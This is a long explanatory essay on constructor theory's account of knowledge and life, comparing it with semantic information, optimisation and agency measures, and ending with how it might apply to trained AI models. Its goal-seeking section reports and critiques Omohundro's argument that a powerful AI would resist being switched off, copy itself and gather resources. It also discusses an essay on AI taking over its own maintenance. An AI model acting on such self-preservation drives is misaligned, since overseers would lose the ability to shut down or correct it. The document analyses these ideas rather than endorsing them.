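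A three-qubit machine cannot show what happens in the limit of infinite size and use, so that part of the argument depends on theory. Violaris and Marletto (2022), in *The irreversibility cost of purifying Szilard's engine*, calculated the limit by ignoring entanglement between the machine's qubits, which is reasonable when the interaction is very weak. At η = 0.01 they found the expected contrast between the two tasks. But at η = 0.1, relative deterioration for the mixing task fell until the machine had about 20 qubits and 20 uses, then began to rise. They suspect that the neglected entanglement caused the rise. Their exact simulations stopped at three qubits and three uses, so they could not test this explanation.

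The experiment shows that a task can be easier to perform repeatedly than its reverse even when every underlying step is reversible. Quantum theory predicted all the results, so the experiment does not test constructor theory against it. Different results would have led physicists to suspect the apparatus first, then quantum theory.

Relative deterioration detects a difference between the two machines that entropy, the usual measure of disorder, misses. Violaris and Marletto point out that the entropy changes in the two tasks are equal and opposite, so entropy alone can't explain why one machine would wear out faster. A later thesis, *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025), reports that a version of the homogeniser without quantum coherence converges in the same way. The effect may therefore not be limited to quantum machines, which makes it more reasonable to look for it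 in larger ones.

Before applying steadiness to organisms such as bacteria, one would still have to redefine it to measure the loss of an ability. It compares a machine's exact state with its original state, whereas a constructor only has to keep the attribute that lets it perform its task. This makes little difference for a homogeniser that barely changes, but a healthy bacterium constantly replaces its molecules, so its steadiness would drop to almost nothing within moments.

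### The proposed test for life

The review's central conjecture about life is that a system that deteriorates less in noisy surroundings must contain more knowledge. Marletto and colleagues suggest testing this by disturbing self-maintaining systems, biological or artificial, and comparing how much each deteriorates. Experimenters might vary the temperature, destabilise the chemistry, apply radiation or interfere with the signals inside a cell.

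Researchers would then measure deterioration by, for example, how accurately the system reproduces, how stable its structure is, how efficiently it uses energy or how long it lasts. They would also need a *proxy* for knowledge, a measurable quantity that rises and falls with it. The review suggests algorithmic complexity, error-correction capacity, adaptive flexibility, or the amount of information needed to reproduce the system's maintenance processes. If the conjecture is right, organisms with elaborate repair mechanisms should deteriorate less than simpler ones, and systems with little knowledge should fail quickly once the noise passes some threshold.

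The conjecture must be restricted to self-maintaining systems. The iron catalyst used to make ammonia works for years in a hot, high-pressure reactor. Some bacteria also make ammonia from nitrogen, using an enzyme that oxygen quickly destroys. The iron deteriorates far less than the enzyme, but only the enzyme comes from a recipe. If the conjecture covered every approximate constructor, this comparison would refute it. It doesn't refute the narrower version, because the iron does not repair or replace itself.

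### Does the test assume its own answer?

Suppose experimenters compare two strains of *E. coli* that differ only in whether mismatch repair works, using error-correction capacity as the proxy for knowledge and the accuracy of DNA copying as the measure of deterioration. The strain with working repair will score better on both, because both measure how accurately it copies DNA. The experiment could hardly come out any other way, so it would provide no evidence for the conjecture.

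Adaptive flexibility has the same weakness if it means the ability to keep functioning when conditions change. Experimenters could reduce the overlap by measuring the two quantities differently, for example by counting the genes involved in repair before exposing the cells to any noise. The result would then be a genuine but unsurprising finding.

Algorithmic complexity avoids this circularity, but it doesn't measure knowledge. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A random sequence has the highest complexity, because no program can print it without in effect listing its letters. An organism could therefore raise the complexity of its genome by accumulating random junk DNA. Conversely, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives about a thousand times the radiation dose that would kill a person, although its genome is only about a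 thousandth as long as ours. Resistance to radiation depends on the right repair processes, not on the total amount of information.

The information needed to reproduce a system's maintenance processes is closest to the definition of knowledge. To measure it, one has to decide how much information to leave out of the count because the surroundings or the laws of physics supply it. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proves a related result for simple artificial worlds in which a fixed rule determines what offspring each object has. In one family of worlds, an object has offspring only if part of it matches a particular string of *L* bits, which the rule also contains. An observer who altered the object and counted offspring would find that only one variant in 2ᴸ had any, and would attribute *L* bits of design to the object. The observer would have to compare the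 object with the rule to discover that the rule already contained those bits.

Marletto's condition of no-design laws addresses the same difficulty by requiring that the laws do not already contain the organism's design. The proof implies that disturbing organisms and recording how they fare cannot by itself establish that the condition holds. The proof also shows that measuring information is not enough without intervening. If an object's instructions fully describe its machinery, one cannot tell from the description alone whether the object builds new machinery from the instructions or copies the old machinery directly.

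Even a well-designed experiment with a positive result would be weak evidence for constructor theory in particular, because evolutionary biologists would also expect organisms from harsh environments to have better repair systems. Stronger evidence would come from confirming a prediction that does not follow from ordinary biology, such as the minimum amount of knowledge a system needs to survive a given level of noise. The review predicts that such thresholds exist but gives no formula for them.

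### Semantic information

A measure from outside constructor theory overcomes some of these problems. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define *semantic information* as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing. To measure it, they break the correlation between the system and its surroundings and calculate how much worse the system becomes at keeping itself in existence.

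Let X be the system and Y its environment. Their starting states share the following amount of mutual information, the measure that Flint also tried:

I(X₀; Y₀) = Σ p(x₀, y₀) log₂ [p(x₀, y₀) / (p(x₀) p(y₀))]

where the sum covers every combination of starting states. To scramble this information completely, Kolchinsky and Wolpert replace p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀) p(y₀). Each state of the system then occurs as often as before, and so does each state of the environment, but neither gives any clue to the other. They let the original and scrambled versions run until a later time τ and compare a measure of the system's continued existence, its *viability* V:

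ΔV = V(original, at τ) − V(scrambled, at τ)

The simplest example is an animal whose food is equally likely to be at site A or site B. It remembers where the food is, and has time to visit only one site before it starves. Scrambling changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Food at A | Food at B |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers A | ½ becomes ¼ | 0 becomes ¼ |
| Remembers B | 0 becomes ¼ | ½ becomes ¼ |

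Before scrambling, the mutual information is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Afterwards it is zero, and the animal's chance of survival has fallen from 1 to ½.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not usually measure viability as a chance of survival, because one would first have to specify which arrangements of matter count as alive. They use negative entropy instead:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum covers the system's possible states at time τ. Living arrangements are a minute fraction of all the ways to arrange the same atoms, so a system whose entropy is high is very unlikely to be alive. Suppose, unrealistically, that the animal has one living state and 1,024 equally likely dead ones. With its memory intact it is certain to be in the living state, so V = 0. After scrambling, its entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits, so V = −6. One bit of information about food has preserved six bits of viability.

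The animal may also have information that makes no difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine that it has 1,000 further bits about its surroundings that do not help it survive. Complete scrambling would destroy all 1,001 bits without revealing which one mattered. They therefore also consider partial scrambling, in which a function φ groups some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the least that one can keep without changing the viability:

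semantic information = min I_φ(X₀; Y₀), subject to V_φ = V(original)

For this animal the answer is 1 bit.

In a slightly richer computer model, the food is at one of five sites in a row and the agent starts in the middle. The agent has exact information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one site of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle sites. Only about 1.37 bits of the information, or roughly 60 per cent, affect its survival.

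The method gives sensible answers for some of the cases that troubled Flint. Rocks swapped between fields would last just as long, so the traces that a rock carries of its surroundings have almost no value to it. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter would be more likely to starve if someone moved the bird to another forest.

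The measure also counts short-lived information, which constructor theory's definition leaves out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information that a system acquires over time separately from information it has at the start, and scramble the flow of information from the environment at each step. A pedestrian's awareness of an approaching car would count, because a pedestrian without it is more likely to die. Information can also have negative value, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it.

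The results depend on choices such as the timescale, the boundary between system and environment, and the measure of viability. Negative entropy, one such measure, doesn't track identity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a person who turned into a rhinoceros would have lost no viability.

### A simulated forager

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, were the first to apply the method in detail to an ecological model. Their simulated forager moves at a constant speed across a square and burns fuel at a constant rate. Pieces of food appear at random and decay. The forager detects food within a distance *R*, turns towards it and collects it once it is within a smaller distance *r*. It dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its average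 lifetime.

The researchers scrambled the forager's information by making its sense of direction less accurate. At noise level *q*, which ranges from 0 to 1, the forager heads off at a random angle within 180*q* degrees on either side of the food. Each detection gives it log₂(1/q) bits of information. They simulated 10,000 lifetimes at each of 200 noise levels.

Small amounts of noise made almost no difference, because the forager still passed close enough to the food to collect it. Beyond a certain level it began to miss, and its lifetime dropped sharply. The researchers call this point the *semantic threshold* and derive it from geometry:

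critical noise = (1/π) × arcsin(r/R)

For a forager that can detect food ten times as far away as it can reach, the critical noise is about 0.032, which corresponds to about 5 bits per detection. If it could detect food twice as far away, it would need roughly one more bit, because distant food is a smaller target. The threshold does not depend on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel. It was also the same for all four styles of movement the team tried, including straight lines and random walks.

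Researchers have since applied the approach to other models. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) uses it for a simulated bacterium that navigates by sensing chemicals. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) uses it for an imaginary planet whose daisies help regulate the temperature while its star's brightness fluctuates, and finds a semantic threshold for the whole biosphere. In these models, the programmer knows every variable. Scrambling one kind of information without changing anything else would be much harder in a real organism.

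Researchers disagree about whether the measure depends on the observer. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and *The Physics of Life* (2025) likewise describes it as a product of the system's own dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses it, though they hope someone will find an objective way to derive it. Their description fits the forager better. The simulated dynamics determine its lifetime, but the researchers chose to define viability by lifetime. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, avoids the choice by dropping viability and measuring how much scrambling changes the system's future in any respect. As a result, his measure no longer singles out information that helps a system survive.

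### Does the system last, or the information?

Semantic information and constructor-theoretic knowledge both depend on what would happen if the information were different, and both involve persistence. But semantic information concerns what a system needs in order to last, while constructor theory defines knowledge as information that causes itself to last.

Semantic information is not always knowledge, and knowledge is not always semantic information. The forager's reading of where the next piece of food lies is semantic information, but it does not last as knowledge does, because the next reading replaces it. The insulin gene is a clear case of knowledge. Yet if every animal in a population has the same version of the gene, the gene does not vary with the environment, so the mutual information between the gene and the environment is zero. The gene then carries no semantic information in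 Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, even though the animals would die without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the alternative of scrambling the information that parts of a system have about one another, but leave this for later work.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a measure closer to Marletto's account of cells, the *Semantic Closure Index*. It would estimate how far a system builds and maintains its own interpreters, giving more weight to those that matter more for its survival. Ribosomes are interpreters because they translate RNA sequences into proteins. A bacterium makes its own ribosomes, whereas a virus uses those of its host, so the bacterium should score higher. Under constructor theory's definition, the genes of both count as knowledge, because the definition doesn't require information to maintain everything that reads it.

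One could adapt the scrambling method to constructor theory's definition by altering the information and recording whether the information itself survives, rather than the system that holds it. For information *x* in a stated environment, the score after a time τ might be

P(x survives to τ) − average of P(x′ survives to τ) over variants x′

where each variant starts in the place of *x*. Neither Kolchinsky and Wolpert nor the 2026 review proposes this formula, but it follows from the condition that most variants would last less well. A working insulin gene would score highly and a stretch of junk DNA would score about zero. Researchers could make the same kind of comparison for an AI model by altering its weights.

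This score would still depend on which variants one included and how long one waited. A bird's correct memory of its food stores might score well over a single winter, since a bird with a wrong memory would starve and its memory would be lost. Over ten years the score would be close to zero, because neither memory would last. The formula has the advantage of not using error-correction capacity or complexity as a stand-in for knowledge. But because it measures persistence directly, it could not provide independent evidence that knowledge causes persistence.

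### Objections to the physics

Constructor theory's account of knowledge also depends on whether its general approach to physics is sound. Critics can object that ordinary physics already includes statements about what is impossible. For example, nothing can send a signal faster than light, no device can copy an arbitrary quantum state, and no machine can run forever without a source of energy.

Marletto and colleagues accept these examples, but reply that physicists have no common language in which such statements are fundamental, and treat most of them as consequences of laws of motion. In his founding paper, Deutsch reverses this order, so that what happens follows from what could happen. The review adds that small extensions to existing theories would not help, because the style of explanation would stay the same.

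This is a reasonable defence of the language, but a new language does not by itself add to physics. New content has to come from principles such as interoperability. Marletto and colleagues also hope that deeper principles will one day single out the known laws of motion, including the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change. Their current candidate is that close to every possible task there are impossible ones. They have not settled how to define "close", so the principle does not yet exclude anything.

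A more technical objection is that two of the theory's principles may be incompatible. One is locality, which the gravity experiment also relies on. The other is the *composition principle*, which Deutsch and Marletto state as the requirement that any combination of possible tasks is also possible. For example, if ore can be turned into steel and steel into car doors, it must be possible to turn ore into car doors.

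The objection comes from work on *process theory*, which describes physics in terms of how processes combine, one after another or side by side. *Constructor Theory as Process Theory* (Gogioso, Waseem and colleagues, 2024) translated the basic ideas of constructor theory into this framework, partly to encourage collaboration between the two fields. Waseem then argued in an Oxford thesis, *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2024, online May 2026), that quantum theory as it stands cannot satisfy both principles.

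The difficulty comes from entanglement. In the usual formulation of quantum theory, complete descriptions of two entangled qubits taken separately do not add up to a complete description of the pair. One can describe the pair as a whole, but then an action on one qubit changes a state that belongs to both. Waseem knows of no formulation that is both fully local and fully compositional, and concludes that constructor theory must give up one of the two principles unless someone finds such a formulation. Waseem prefers to give up locality, and argues that an existing approach, categorical quantum mechanics, could then serve as a constructor theory of quantum physics.

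Deutsch has defended locality since at least 2000, when he and Patrick Hayden described quantum theory in a way that gives each qubit its own record of its past interactions. These records change only through local interactions, but the description also needs a fixed overall state, and some philosophers of physics argued that non-locality remained hidden in that state. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) answers that tasks can be specified without this state because it never changes. That reply came almost a decade before Waseem's thesis and concerns only locality, so it doesn't settle whether the local description also meets the requirements of composition. The 2026 review still relies on both principles.

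The outcome would matter more for the gravity experiment than for the definition of knowledge. Without locality, entanglement between the two masses would no longer show that gravity is non-classical. The definition of knowledge requires only copyable information that affects its own survival, and genes meet that description however physicists formulate quantum theory. Marletto's argument about life depends more on composition, because she explains an accurate factory or cell as a long sequence of simple tasks that a recipe puts together.

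## Does self-preserving information amount to having a goal?

Constructor theory has no definition of a goal. In the ordinary sense, a system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome and changes its behaviour when something gets in the way. Deutsch and Marletto do not compare steering with performing a task or with self-preservation, but applying their definitions to a few cases shows that the three differ.

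### Repeating, lasting and steering

A constructor must be able to repeat its task, but it does not have to find its own substrates. Deutsch calls whatever presents them to the constructor the "user", whether or not it is human.

Steering can look like a special kind of task, with many inputs and one output:

{x₁ → y, x₂ → y, …, xₙ → y}

A device that brings a room to 20 degrees from any starting temperature performs a task of this form. But so does a steamroller, which turns many different surfaces into a flat one without aiming at flatness. The notation does not show whether a device would use another method if its usual one stopped working.

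The iron that catalyses ammonia production repeats its task for years, but it does nothing to preserve itself and does not steer the reaction towards ammonia. It speeds up the reaction in both directions, so if there is more ammonia than the equilibrium amount for the temperature and pressure, the iron helps to break it down.

A thermostat steers a room toward a set temperature, so it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. It does nothing to preserve itself, but manufacturers keep copying its design because it works. They would drop most variants, such as one that heated a room only when it was already hot. The design therefore counts as knowledge under constructor theory's definition.

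Many bacteria do all three things. They reproduce, their DNA preserves itself, and they swim towards food, correcting their course as they go.

A chess program steers towards checkmate in game after game, whatever its opponent does, but it does nothing during a game to preserve itself. Its code may still count as knowledge, since people keep strong programs and most random changes to the code would make them play badly or crash.

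A resistance fighter who dies blowing up a bridge has a goal and may overcome many obstacles to reach it. But the fighter cannot repeat a fatal act, and so is not a constructor for that task. The fighter had a goal whether the ideas behind the act spread because of the death or disappear with their last supporter.

| | Repeats the task? | Preserves itself? | Steers towards an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
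| Iron catalyst | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | The design does, the device does not | Yes, a set temperature |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, food |
| Chess program | Yes | The code may, through its users | Yes, checkmate |
| Person who dies for a cause | No | No, though the ideas may | Yes, the cause |

Unlike these five, a working copy of LINE-1, a self-copying DNA sequence, preserves itself without steering. If something blocks its copying, it has no other method.

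### Do goals lead to self-preservation?

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead a sufficiently powerful AI system to protect itself. His example is a chess-playing robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players (Self-Aware Systems, *Rational agents have universal drives*, 2013). The robot chooses whichever actions it expects to produce the most wins. It can't play chess once someone has switched it off (Omohundro, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), so it will try to stop people from doing that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. For similar reasons, it will try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources.

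Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is about to switch it off. If it could reduce that chance to 40 per cent by giving up ten games, it would gain 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected wins and lose ten. A robot one move from checkmate, whose only goal was to win the current game, would gain almost nothing from lowering that chance. The argument is therefore stronger when the goal extends further into the future.

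Whether a goal-seeking system tries to preserve itself also depends on what it can foresee and do. An ordinary chess program can only move pieces, and its calculations don't represent an off switch. Omohundro's reasoning concerns what a capable goal-seeker would do, so it is not evidence about how any existing AI model behaves.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A designer might give the robot a second goal that outweighs winning. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds some unusual exceptions. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may destroy itself to let the stronger one take over, because the stronger one will still pursue that goal. An AI with the goal of using as few resources as possible would not try to acquire more.

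Omohundro argues that an AI would also protect the stored description of its goal. If an arsonist turned a book-loving agent into one that wanted to burn books, the agent would then act against its original goal. He allows three exceptions:

- The goal might itself reward changing the stored description.
- The description might take up so much storage that the system deletes parts it does not expect to need.
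- The system might adopt a costly desire for revenge and reveal it to rivals, in order to deter attacks.

A goal that a system protects in this way is information that keeps itself in existence, but it may not meet the other condition for knowledge, that most variants would last less well. If Omohundro is right, the system would have protected almost any other goal just as well. The choice of chess over draughts then makes no difference to how long the goal lasts, so it fails the condition, as the shape of Theseus's ship does. The machinery for planning and self-protection does count as knowledge, because most changes to it would stop it working.

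The more widely Omohundro's argument applies, the less we can learn about a system's goals from constructor theory's definition of knowledge. We can learn more where the system's surroundings favour some goals over others, for example where engineers delete systems whose goals they dislike.

### Does a gene want anything?

Few biologists mean it literally when they say that genes "want" to be copied. Marletto also explains the appearance of design without appealing to purposes, and she describes selection as blind and passive.

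The theory therefore supplies only "as if" purpose. A gene exists today because its earlier copies had effects that led to more copying, and one can often predict its effects by treating it as if it aimed to be copied. But the gene does not change its effects when they are about to stop leading to more copying. Deutsch's imagined gene for nesting in March would still make birds nest in March in a year when frost was going to kill all the chicks. The population would adapt only later, after birds with other variants had left more offspring.

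An organism can have goals, but they need not include preserving its genes. A bird looks for food and a nest site rather than for ways to copy its DNA. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, though its genes survive in its relatives. People who use contraception knowingly prevent their genes from being passed on. So even when self-preserving information builds a system that pursues goals, finding out what those goals are requires studying the system's behaviour. Two proposals from AI safety research offer ways to do this.

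### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), written before his essays on knowledge, Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of *target* states. It continues to do so after something disturbs it.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising

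f(x) = (x² − 2)²

It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, replacing *x* with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate gradually returns to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But the function has a second minimum at −√2, so an estimate reset to −3 would end up there instead, contrary to Flint's claim that the program would recover from any number.

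A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimising system, though a weak one. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lets the combined system recover from more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A satellite is not an optimising system, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. Neither is a rock on a beach, which holds together but does not move towards anything. A team of builders does qualify, because they replace any walls that someone removes overnight. The Athenians who maintained Theseus's ship would qualify for the same reason.

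Flint's definition covers systems that steer but do nothing to preserve information about themselves, such as the square-root program. He also considers how easily one could redirect a system. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, but no change that small would make the ball roll to a new place by itself. This comparison comes close to locating the robot's goal, which constructor theory's definition of knowledge cannot do.

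On the other hand, constructor theory can distinguish parts of a system that Flint treats as a whole. A growing tree is an optimising system, since it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Flint argues that no part of the tree does the optimising, because the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and altering it in one cell would hardly affect the tree. Under constructor theory, the DNA can be the tree's recipe without steering the tree. Knowledge can also exist when it isn't steering anything, as in a cookbook on a shelf.

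Flint's requirement that the target set be small is hard to meet in a closed system with reversible laws, because many distinct states cannot turn into fewer. This is also why Marletto's model organism has to produce waste. As the ball comes to rest, its energy becomes heat, and the whole system ends up with at least as many possible microscopic states as it began with. The target is small only if one counts the positions of the ball and ignores the heat. Yet Flint counts arrangements of all matter when he excludes the universe as a whole because its disordered final states make up nearly all possible states. He notes that some systems converge in only some respects, but his definition does not specify which respects count. *Defining optimization* treats finding a precise definition as an unsolved research problem.

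### Systems that would act differently

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an *agent* as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

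They illustrate their test with a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose experimenters now usually put the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse trying to get the cheese will start choosing left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse to the side it didn't choose.

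Further experiments can separate the goal from the means. The mouse adapts to the ice only because the ice's position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the experimenters removed that connection, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. It would still adapt to changes that affected whether it got the cheese, even if getting the cheese led to nothing else. The test can therefore show whether a system has a goal and what that goal is.

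A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. It would switch the cooler on when the room was cold and make the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards, in the same way. Training in a changed environment would produce different behaviour, but a program whose training has finished usually will not adapt to the change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

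Some finished programs do adapt. If a chess program works out its moves from a table of rules, updating the table for a new version of chess will change how the program plays.

The reasoning about thermostats also applies to natural selection. If a gene's effects changed, a different variant would eventually spread, so a gene and the selection process together behave like an agent whose goal is copying. This gives "as if" purpose a more exact meaning. But selection adapts only through differences in survival and reproduction, and the test does not distinguish this kind of adaptation from foresight because it lets the mouse learn from repeated trials.

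Genes and thermostat designs hold the results of earlier adaptation, but they are not agents by themselves, and the test does not show how they last. Constructor theory's definition of knowledge applies to them because it concerns how information causes itself to remain in existence, not whether it can adapt.

The test's results depend on which variables the researchers include. In an *actor-critic* program, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward each will bring. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, but a coarser model contains only one. The test also assumes that agents always make the best choice available to them, and it wrongly treats a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent.

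This account explains the case of the resistance fighter more easily than constructor theory does. If the fighter would leave the bridge standing after learning that destroying it would help the enemy, the fighter was acting for the sake of the cause. This is true whether or not the fighter or the cause survives.

### Choice and free will

A system can pass this test even if the laws of physics fix everything it does. Freiberger's *Life, choice, and other problems* (2020) quotes Marletto on the usual view that the initial state of the universe and the laws of motion determine everything, including what happens in the brain. On this view, a person deciding between two options "is not really choosing". In his foreword to *The Science of Can and Can't*, excerpted in Psybertron's *A Kite's Eye View* (2021), Deutsch complains that causation, free will and choice are dismissed as merely psychological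 in the traditional conception of science.

Constructor theory gives causes and unrealised alternatives a place in fundamental physics, but that is not enough for free will. Turning left and turning right may both be possible tasks for a person at a junction, but a comet can follow many paths in the same sense. Even if the laws of motion follow from deeper principles, as Marletto and colleagues expect, deterministic laws would still fix what happens. Freiberger says that constructor theory cannot yet explain free will.

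*Constructing a theory of life* (Frankel, 2020) describes work by Sara Imari Walker, a theoretical physicist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University, with Marletto on what they call "causal mechanics". They start from constructor theory's definition of knowledge and aim to explain how observers use knowledge to shape their own future without breaking the laws of physics. Walker suggests that nature may tend to create as many physical states and paths as possible. She argues that nature should therefore favour free will, because people who act as individual agents open up more possibilities.

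Walker planned to explore this with cellular automata. Each grid would follow a fixed, reversible rule, and the grids would influence one another only through their large-scale states. She would compare them with ordinary automata to see which better represented living processes. George Ellis, an expert on complex systems, called her approach "extremely interesting and important", but warned that cellular automata alone do not always support broad conclusions.

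Such a model could show that large-scale influences produce more varied behaviour, but not that anything in it had free will in the sense that determinism threatens. If the rules and the connections between grids are fixed, each starting state still has only one future.

Deutsch connects choice with knowledge differently. Whether people carry out a transformation that they could bring about almost always depends on their reasons for choosing it over rival proposals. He therefore counts moral knowledge among the things that determine what happens in the physical world.

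This is also why Deutsch doubts that humans are universal constructors. He imagines a message from space that tells humanity to perform some task, followed by the materials for it. The message might begin with a threat or an offer of the secret of immortality. People might obey once, but he thinks neither would reliably keep them as willing to obey the next message, because their ideas could change in the meantime.

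## How would the definition apply to a trained AI model?

Deutsch and Marletto developed constructor theory's definition of knowledge for genes and human ideas. The published theory does not cover trained AI models, so any conclusion about a model is an inference from the wording of the definition.

A language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, turns text into a response. How it responds depends on its *weights*, which are usually billions of numbers. The weights start out random. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. The developer then usually stops adjusting the weights and copies them to many computers.

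### Earlier attempts to connect the theory with AI

In November 2022 someone writing as A.H. on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, asked whether constructor theory could help with *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. A physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine with a billion gears without calculating the torque on any of them. A.H. hoped researchers could similarly rule out harmful behaviour in a model without tracing the effects of every weight.

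A.H. tried the idea on a model with one input and one output, both normally between 0 and 1. In the training data the output roughly equals the input, but the data include no inputs above 0.9. Any output above 0.95 counts as a disaster. Training fits a straight line,

y = Wx + b

and arrives at W ≈ 1 and b ≈ 0. Every test with inputs below 0.9 gives a safe result, but an input of 0.99 gives an output of about 0.99.

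A.H. remedies this by requiring W + b < 0.95 during training. An upward-sloping line is highest at x = 1, where its value is W + b, so no permitted input can then cause the disaster. The new line has W ≈ 0.9 and b ≈ 0.04. It is less accurate, giving 0.85 instead of 0.9 for an input of 0.9, but its output never exceeds 0.94.

The example depends on a distinction that Deutsch also draws, between things that never happen and things that cannot happen. Before the remedy, the model had produced no dangerous outputs only because it happened not to have received the inputs that would cause them.

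After a couple of months' work, A.H. concluded that constructor theory probably has little to offer alignment. One main reason is that the behaviour people want to forbid in AI is subtle and varied, whereas all perpetual motion machines share a feature that physicists can define mathematically. Anyone who could define the AI behaviour as neatly as "y > 0.95" would already have solved much of the problem, with or without constructor theory. The other main reason is that the theory has few tools alignment researchers could use. A.H. had hoped for general theorems about how to get from a forbidden outcome to a restriction on a system's internal rules, and found none.

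Both reasons are persuasive, but they concern statements about impossibility. A.H. did not try to apply the definition of knowledge, so the negative verdict does not settle whether that definition applies to a trained AI model.

*Instrumental convergence without agency*, a later forum essay, comes closer. It cites A.H.'s post as a negative view and draws on Marletto's theory of life instead. It is about *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Omohundro's argument that systems with very different goals would all try to keep running. The essay treats a model's weights as a stored recipe and examines what keeps that recipe in existence.

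The essay's answer starts from the fact that any component can perform only so many maintenance tasks before it needs help. For the system to last longer, something must shield the component, repair it or replace it. A data centre does all three for a model: cooling protects the disks, technicians fix faulty machines, and software moves files off failing ones. The essay concludes that people and AI already form a joint self-maintaining system, and that the important question is when AI will take over the maintenance.

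The essay is less convincing when it says that physics forces drives for self-preservation and acquiring resources on anything that persists in this way. A wheat plant needs water, but it doesn't follow that it will find a way to stop a farmer from turning off the irrigation. The essay recognises that its checklist gives the same result for a bacterium and a dangerous AI. To distinguish them, it proposes counting the different sets of future tests that a system could still pass at various checkpoints, using the smallest count possible for any design that does the same job. But a mechanical counter that rings a bell on every thousandth press needs a thousand distinguishable states and has no goals, so the count seems to measure memory rather than goals.

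### Four candidates for the self-preserving information

Deciding whether a model contains knowledge first requires specifying which information is supposed to preserve itself. There are at least four candidates, and each depends on different things to copy and repair it.

| Candidate | What copies it? | What repairs it? | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file of weights | File-copying software | Error-correcting hardware and backups | Computers, and people who choose which models to keep |
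| A mechanism learned within the weights | The same software, along with the rest of the file | Training, while it continues | The training data, the loss and the model's other weights |
| A text prompt or persona | People and software that reuse the text | People who restore wording that worked | A particular model and its users |
| The human practice of running the model | Teaching, documents and imitation | Colleagues who notice mistakes | Companies, customers and suppliers |

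All four are information, since each could have been different and people or machines can copy it. All four also have causal power. The weights, for instance, are unchanged after each response, so the model can respond again. A model in use is a good approximation to a constructor if its task is defined to include the electricity it consumes and the heat it gives off. The definition is harder to apply where it requires that the information help cause its own survival and that most variants survive less well.

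Copying software treats every file alike, so the contents of a model's weights file have no effect on the copying itself. They matter earlier, when people decide what to keep. If someone shuffled all the numbers in the file, the model would produce gibberish and its developer would delete it. Compared with variants like this, the whole file meets the definition's remaining conditions.

Much of the detail in a trained model's file has little or no effect on how the model behaves. Developers often round each weight from 16 bits to 8 or even 4, with little effect on performance. They can also reorder the units in a layer, together with their connections, without changing any response. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. The choice among them is arbitrary, but recording it takes about 8,500 bits. The knowledge, if there is any, therefore belongs to a large set of files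 that behave alike.

A developer might also archive every model it trains, good or bad. The shuffled file would last as long as the original in that archive, so neither would count as knowledge relative to the archive.

A model may contain a learned mechanism, a part that does an identifiable job, such as matching an opening bracket with a closing one. It is copied with the rest of the file, as a gene is copied with its chromosome. During training, when software constantly changes the weights according to what they do, the mechanism fits the description of preserving itself better than the whole file does.

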